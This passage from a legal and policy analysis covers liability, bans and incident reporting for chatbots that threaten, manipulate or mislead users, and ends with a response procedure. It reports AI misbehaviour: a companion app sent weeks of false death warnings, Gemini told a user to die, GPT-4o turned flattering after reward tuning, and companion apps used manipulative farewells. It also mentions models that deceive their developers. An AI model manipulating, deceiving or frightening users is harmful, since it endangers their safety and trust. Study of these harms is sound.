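Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under Article 11, they cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, which includes nearly every commercial chatbot.

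The *development-risk defence* is more promising. A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but it cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect that nobody could fix, so it would not be enough for a company like xAI to show that nobody had yet stopped chatbots from reinforcing delusions. States can also remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

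A court may reduce the award if the claimant was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by designing a cruel character that the claimant then used. Companies cannot avoid these rules through their terms of use.

### A student frightened for a day

Suppose a student in Lithuania is doing homework with a chatbot released in 2027, and it tells her, without provocation, to die. She is frightened for a day, sleeps badly that night and recovers without seeing a doctor.

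She would have little trouble with most of her claim. The chatbot is a product, and its developer is the manufacturer. A homework assistant that tells its user to die also looks like an obvious malfunction. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, and a court could reasonably treat the message the same way.

Her claim fails under Article 6, which covers damage. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the preamble, the damage must also be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A day of fear does not meet these conditions. She cannot claim the fear as pain and suffering either, because the directive covers such losses only when they result from damage that qualifies.

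She probably could not obtain the company's records either, because her claim for compensation is not plausible without an injury. The directive leaves other national laws in place, so she could still sue for fault or for a violation of her dignity if Lithuanian law allows it. Many American states also limit claims for distress alone, although the missing element there is physical contact rather than a medical condition.

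### A widow diagnosed after weeks of false warnings

Suppose a widow, also in Lithuania, uses a companion app released in 2027. For three weeks it tells her that a gang is watching her flat and plans to kill her. She stops sleeping and going to work, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with an anxiety disorder.

She has to prove the disorder, and the diagnosis should be enough if the psychiatrist can explain how the disorder affects her general health. Her saved messages and medical records should make her claim plausible enough for her to request disclosure of the full chat logs, the character's instructions, safety test results and complaints from other users. If the company did not hand over relevant evidence, the court would presume that the app was defective.

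If the company complied, she might argue that the warnings were an obvious malfunction. The company would probably reply that it sells interactive fiction and that killers are normal in thrillers. But if its logs show that the app introduced the gang, used her real address, and continued after she wrote that she was too scared to sleep, the court could find a defect without any presumption, because the public may expect a companion app to stop a story that a user believes and fears.

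Causation would be harder to prove, since her grief might have caused the disorder. The court could presume the link if her illness were typical of the defect, but the European Parliament and Council say that this presumption should rest mainly on similar cases, and there are few so far. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove suits her better. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and the link between a medicine and an illness, and she would not have to explain how the model works.

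She would still have to show that the app was a likely cause. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and the directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. A judge who thought there was a 60 percent chance that the app had caused her illness might reject her claim under a strict ordinary standard of proof but accept it with the presumption. The company could respond with evidence that she had been treated for anxiety or had feared the gang before she downloaded the app.

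If she won, she could recover the cost of therapy and her lost earnings, plus compensation for her suffering as far as Lithuanian law allows. She would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act works differently, by prohibiting certain systems whether or not an injured person sues. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

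1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
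4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator does not have to show that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because it is enough that the system has that effect. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits a user's vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous exercise without rest or water. The ban could apply if some users would foreseeably follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, even though the company meant to improve their health.

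The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to reintroduce a requirement of intent. The Commission, however, says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for instance because they learned to from their training data or from human ratings. Williams and colleagues produced that kind of behaviour by training a model on simulated users' approval. Still, a court could read "purposefully" more strictly. The Commission's guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the bans, and they are not binding. The Court of Justice has the final say, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

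The Act does not define *significant harm*. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Psychological harm can qualify. The Commission mentions companion apps that make users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, citing the Replika study by Zhang and colleagues. Short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they occur often.

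### Does an isolated outburst qualify?

An outburst like Gemini's message to Reddy would probably not violate the ban. One sudden insult does not look much like a technique, and Reddy did not report that it had distorted any decision. The Commission also excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. An outburst that led a reader to attempt suicide would be harmful enough, but a regulator would still have to show that the system had used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

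The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested come closer, because they used recognisable techniques and kept people talking after they had decided to leave. But staying in a chat for another minute is not significant harm, so a regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as compulsive use over several months.

Ani's warnings to Hourican are the best candidate for the ban. Ani gave him false information over two weeks, and he armed himself and went outside because of it. Serious injury was reasonably likely, even though nobody got hurt. xAI could call the warnings *hallucinations*, meaning false statements that a model generates without its developer intending them. The guidelines suggest that a system that hallucinates incidentally may fall outside the ban, in particular if the company has informed users of its limits, built in suitable safeguards and kept it out of sensitive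 contexts. But two weeks of consistent warnings would be difficult to describe as incidental.

Anyone can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine doesn't compensate the user, but the violation might help a private claim, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. It is uncertain whether the manipulation ban is such a rule, but the Commission describes the Act as following a "product safety logic".

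### Objections to the medical threshold and the cost

The distinction between the student's fear and the widow's illness may depend on which edition of a medical manual a doctor uses. The directive's preamble refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases without naming an edition. The tenth edition lists "acute stress reaction", which can fade within hours or days, as a mental disorder, but the eleventh classifies it as a normal response to an extreme event. A claimant with a brief but severe reaction might therefore have a recognised disorder under the tenth edition but not the eleventh.

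The requirement that the damage affect general health should exclude most such cases under either edition. The threshold still leaves out people who cannot afford a psychiatrist or are too ashamed to see one. Reed Smith expects compensation for pain and suffering to keep varying between states.

Developers' main objection is cost. The law firm blog Inside Privacy expects the directive to lead to more claims, partly because it covers AI and psychological harm, and national law cannot cap what a company owes. Successful claims need not be ruinous. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 users a year each won €50,000 from a service with 100 million users, the total would be €50 million, or 50 cents per user. This leaves out legal fees and the cost of defending weak claims. A small developer could not spread the cost across so many users.

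### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain technical documents and eased their burden of proof against providers and users of AI systems (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It would also have let courts presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

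The proposed AI liability directive had many opponents. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion on it for the European Parliament's internal-market committee, rejected it. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports the argument that new legislation would hurt business and that lawmakers should first see how the product-liability directive worked. In May 2025 the committee called the proposal premature and rejected it by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

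The dispute resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. In an October debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the centre-right Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that national governments had been reluctant and that existing laws covered part of the problem. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports a contrasting view from Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

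Benifei is right about fines, but the withdrawn proposal would have done little for the frightened student. It dealt with proving fault and causation and left each country to decide which kinds of harm to compensate. It might have helped someone in Shambaugh's position more, because a person defamed by an agent cannot use the product-liability directive and may need the operator's records to prove the operator was careless.

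## Telling users and the public after a harmful message

A person who has just read that killers are coming needs to know within minutes whether it is true, but a lawsuit can take years. Other people may have received similar messages without realising that anything had gone wrong. On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Character Technologies, asking them, among other things, to tell users who had been exposed to harmful output (Attorneys General, 2025).

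### What the attorneys general asked for

The letter makes 16 demands, which range from staff training to adjusting conversations to a user's age. Several concern what a company should do once something has gone wrong:

- notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful output
- recall a chatbot if the company cannot stop dangerous output, using procedures that have worked for other products
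- keep a public log of incidents and repairs, and publish response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk output
- publish the specific changes made to training data and tests
- allow independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- publish a protocol for when to report conversations about violence or self-harm to the police, clinicians or parents

The letter's demands about notices, recalls and response times apply to "sycophantic and delusional" output, terms that fit threats badly. It defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including any in which the software seems human. That definition covers Ani's warning to Hourican, but it is so broad that it also covers a wrong train time. Sycophancy means seeking the user's approval, which Gemini's message to Reddy did not do.

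The attorneys general clearly care about hostile messages too, since their examples include chatbots that told children they had no friends and chatbots that threatened to use weapons against adults who tried to separate them from a child. But a company that read the definitions strictly could decide it owed no notice to someone its chatbot had insulted. A definition based on what a reasonable reader would take as a threat would close this gap.

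The letter creates no legal duties. The attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws", mostly meaning existing rules on defective products, warnings and unfair business practices. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026.

### The companies' answers

Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reports that OpenAI issued a statement, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not reply. The companies may have said more in private, because the attorneys general had also asked for meetings (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). None of the 13 companies appears to have publicly promised to notify exposed users.

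Kentucky's attorney general signed the letter, then sued Character Technologies eight days before the deadline. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The lawsuits suggest that whatever OpenAI offered did not satisfy those states, but they do not prove that it ignored the letter.

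### Who needs a notice

The closest existing model for the demand is the notice that companies must send after a data breach, although the letter does not make this comparison. A breach notice is useful because customers don't know about the theft and can still protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

Companies should give priority to notices about false warnings and messages that encouraged delusions, even though insults get more press coverage. A person who believes a false warning does not know it is wrong and may be about to act on it, which makes their position much more like that of a data breach victim. Someone whom a chatbot has told to die already knows what it said, so a notice can offer an apology, an explanation and help, but it does not reveal a hidden danger.

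Even the letter's example of 24 hours is too slow for those messages. Hourican went outside with a hammer the same night. An automatic correction in the conversation, followed by contact from a trained person, would have been more likely to reach him in time.

Notifying users does not reach people at risk who were not in the conversation, such as Will Stancil and the parents in the Texas lawsuit. A company that finds a credible danger to a named person has a reason to contact that person or the police. It should first check whether the user was writing fiction, since a needless police visit can also be dangerous.

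### Finding the messages without reading everyone's conversations

A company must find harmful messages before it can notify the people who received them, and rare messages are hard to detect accurately. In the earlier example, a service sends a billion replies a day, ten of them as abusive as the one Reddy received. If a filter caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in every million harmless replies, it would flag about 1,009 replies a day, of which 1,000 would be harmless. More than 99 percent of automatic notices would therefore go to the wrong person.

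Human reviewers could fix this. At five minutes each, 1,009 replies would take about 84 hours of work a day, or eleven full-time reviewers, which a large company could easily afford. The bigger problem is privacy, because the reviewers would read 1,000 innocent conversations every day, many of them about illness, sex or grief. People might stop confiding in the service, including some who have nobody else to talk to.

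A narrower search would intrude less on users' privacy. When a user reports a message, the company can ask permission to read that conversation, then have software look for close matches in other conversations. Reviewers could see only the flagged reply and a few lines around it, without the user's name, and open the rest only if someone seems to be in danger. This would miss harmful messages that nobody reports and that resemble no known case. Still, a company that already scans replies for safety can't reasonably claim that privacy prevents it from acting on what the scan finds.

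A business that builds an app on another company's model may keep the users' details while the model's provider keeps few or no logs of their conversations. Neither could then notify affected users on its own, so their contract should specify who does what.

### Frightening people twice

A badly written notice could itself cause harm. A user who had laughed at an insult might start to worry after learning that the company considers it dangerous. Another might be distressed again by a message they had managed to forget.

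The risk is worse for someone with a delusion. Ani had told Hourican that xAI was watching him. An email from xAI saying that staff had reviewed his conversations would have seemed to confirm this. It might be better for a user like him to hear first from a relative named as his emergency contact, or from an independent crisis service.

Companies should still send notices despite these concerns, but should word them carefully. A notice should not repeat the message, though the user should be able to ask for a copy. It should explain that software generated the text and name a person to contact. If the company has checked and found that the system had no evidence for its warning, the notice should include that too. For a mild insult that nobody complained about, a general notice on the company's website is probably enough. There seems to be no direct research on how people react to these notices,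 so companies could test the wording on volunteers before they need it.

### OpenAI's rollback as a recall without notices

A chatbot is in some ways easier to recall than a car, because the company can replace the model on its own servers. OpenAI did this after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

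OpenAI's account of 2 May was unusually frank. The company suggested that the new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the check on flattery, and explained how it had missed the problem. The update did well in standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even small updates.

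OpenAI's explanation is much closer to what the attorneys general want than the short replies from Microsoft, Google, Tencent and xAI after their own incidents. But OpenAI did not say how many people had received harmful encouragement or how serious the worst cases were, and it did not publish data that would let outsiders check its explanation. It also does not appear to have contacted users individually, as a manufacturer tries to do when it recalls a heater. A man who had stopped taking his medication that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea would have had to come across a blog post to learn that the praise was a fault.

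A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. Users may also be attached to the faulty version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the model for subscribers within days. The version a company goes back to may have its own faults, so it needs testing too.

The letter also shows why other companies might hesitate to be as frank. The Attorneys General defined sycophancy partly in OpenAI's own words, and cited its account as an admission that such behaviour can raise safety concerns. Even when American courts exclude evidence of a later repair, many admit the investigation that led to it. A possible compromise comes from aviation, where claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages but can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A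 similar rule for AI would need an independent investigator, because a company should not be able to shield evidence just by putting it in its own report.

### Must a company report a threat that injures nobody?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. An incident must fall into one of four categories:

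1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

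A frightening message fits none of these. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only where one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An AI agent that blackmailed one executive would fall far below that threshold.

Developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so Ani's warning probably would not have triggered it even while Hourican was standing in the street with a hammer. In the fourth category, lawmakers did require reports before anyone is hurt, but they applied it to models that deceive their developers and left out models that frighten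 users.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition (New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this deadline differs greatly from California's. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but the law gives injured people no right to sue (IRMI).

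The public would learn little about a particular case from either California's or New York's incident-reporting system. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share their contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public will get annual summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

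SB 243, another Californian law, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. "Please die" from a companion app would arguably fall under this protocol, but a threat to expose someone's secrets would not.

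From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The number of referrals is a better measure of users' distress than of chatbots' behaviour. If Google's account of the Gavalas conversations is right, such a count would have included each hotline message but not the story that was allegedly endangering him. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required a count of suicidal thoughts prompted by the chatbot, as well as outside audits. Lawmakers removed both provisions, which would have produced the kind of evidence that most of these cases lack.

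SB 243 lets a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which may help some users whose only harm is distress. But the violation has to be something like the lack of a protocol, so a company with a reasonable protocol might not break the law when one harmful message gets through.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering psychological harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that lead, even indirectly, to serious harm to a person's health or to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice for following the Act mentions mental as well as physical health, and gives providers 15 days to report such harm and 10 days to report a death. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused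 to sign the code.

The widow who developed an anxiety disorder after weeks of false warnings would have a good case for having the harm reported, but the student who was frightened for a day would not. Even then, the duty to report belongs to the company behind the model, which may never learn of the widow's harm unless the companion app passes on her complaint.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Would a message that only frightened someone count? |
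|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent physical danger | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Nearly the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent physical danger | No |
| SB 243 (California) | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | No |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Serious incidents, including serious harm to mental health | 15 days for harm to health under the code | Usually not, unless it caused serious harm or broke certain rights rules |

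A good rule would probably require companies to report each case in which a user acted dangerously on a threat or false warning, and to report only regular counts of other abusive messages. If every abusive message needed a separate report, a regulator might receive thousands of insults a year and overlook a false warning that sent an armed man into the street. The counts would need a common definition, because otherwise companies that searched harder for abusive messages would find more and look worse.

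### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has done more to ban hostile messages than to require reports of them. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft, in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), prohibited harming users' dignity or mental health through "verbal violence" or emotional manipulation.

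Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows that they keep the ban on verbal violence. The rule on manipulation is narrower in one respect, because it now covers manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Another article requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not to obstruct them by continuing the conversation. That would prohibit many of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues tested.

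The duty to report changed more. Under the draft, a provider that found a major safety risk involving a user had to restrict that person's access, keep records and inform the authorities. The final article covers major risks in the service itself and requires the provider to restrict or suspend the service and keep records. It no longer mentions informing the authorities. This is better for users' privacy, since companies might otherwise have reported troubled people to the state, but it also means providers need not promptly report a dangerous fault to the authorities.

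Regulators can still learn about problems through safety assessments, which providers must submit before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments cover how the provider handles complaints. Providers must also answer complaints within a stated time, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly in danger.

The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so they probably would not cover Yuanbao's insults to a user who wanted help with code. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the rules to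 turn companies away from maximising engagement. The fines alone are unlikely to do this, because they are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life and causes harm. The power to suspend a service is a greater threat to a large company.

### Voluntary reports

People who receive a threatening message can also make it public themselves. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and has a separate form for responses. Its entry on Bing's threats collects seven reports, two of which are tweets by von Hagen and Lazar. A user who has only a screenshot can submit it as a "variant", meaning a similar case that no other outlet has reported. The database's operators cannot compel the company to release its logs. The entry lists Microsoft and OpenAI among both the parties responsible and the parties harmed.

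The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news reports, so it misses insults that users reported only to the company. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney, for example, would probably not have appeared there before Bing's launch. Neither source gives a reliable rate, because both depend on who chose to speak up and what journalists found interesting.

A third approach borrows from computer security, where researchers report a flaw to a company before anyone exploits it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who test them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company whose system might share the flaw. This would have suited the people who found that they could continue Reddy's conversation and get more abusive replies. They posted their results on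 X, but Google's engineers needed them most. A form designed for researchers may still put off a frightened user, so companies should also accept a plain complaint with a screenshot.

### What to do after a harmful message

The following procedure combines the letter's demands with the lessons of the earlier incidents. It is for the company that runs the service, because it can usually reach the user. Some steps will overlap, and nobody should wait for a technical explanation before helping someone in danger.

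1. Preserve the transcript, including deleted replies, hidden instructions, the model's version and its settings. Without these, nobody can tell whether the user provoked the message or what produced it. American companies already have a duty to keep evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and China's measures require providers to keep logs. In other cases this is a recommendation. Users should save their own copy too.

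2. Contact the user and offer support. A person should do this, because an automated reply like the one Character.AI sent in March 2025 does not establish whether anyone is safe. China requires an answer to complaints and help in life-threatening situations, and SB 243 requires crisis referrals for suicidal users of companion chatbots. Contacting everyone else is a recommendation.

3. Grade the severity on the same day, using factors such as how believable the message was and what the user did in response. The grade determines how quickly the company must act and whether a legal deadline has begun. The grading is a recommendation, but missing a deadline because nobody did it could break the law.

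4. Try to reproduce the output by replaying the whole conversation many times on the same version of the model. A single replay proves little, because the model may answer differently each time. If the message appears in 30 of 1,000 replays, the company has a fault that it can study. If it never appears, the company should say so without accusing the user of inventing it. This is a recommendation.

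5. Find the cause. A company that doesn't know why a message appeared can't tell whether a repair will prevent the next one. Those that signed the EU's code must include an analysis of the root cause when they report a serious incident. For most threatening messages, this remains a recommendation.

6. Count the other people exposed, including anyone the output named. One complaint may be the only sign of a fault that affected thousands. The company can search for close matches and estimate the rest from a sample, with the privacy limits described above. This is a recommendation, although the attorneys general's demand for notices would be impossible to meet without it.

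7. Fix the fault and retest before restoring the feature. If a reply that appeared in 30 of 1,000 replays appears in none of 1,000 afterwards, its true rate in that conversation is probably below 0.3 percent. Other conversations need their own tests, and so do harmless requests that the repair might block. China requires providers to restrict a service that poses a major safety risk. Elsewhere, the ordinary duty of reasonable care gives a company a strong reason to fix a fault it knows about, but the retest is a recommendation.

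8. Notify the other people exposed, starting with those who may still believe a false warning. Urgent notices should go out as soon as the company has identified the recipients, even if steps 4 to 7 are unfinished. None of the American, European or Chinese reporting rules described here requires these individual notices, so this is a recommendation. Reports to the authorities are a duty when an incident meets the legal definition.

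9. Publish an account with the date, the product's version, the number of people exposed, the cause, the repair and the results of the retest. It should leave out anything that could identify a user, and say plainly if the cause is still unknown. Other companies can then check their own systems for the same fault, and an outside auditor can compare the account with the complaints the company received. Publication is a recommendation.
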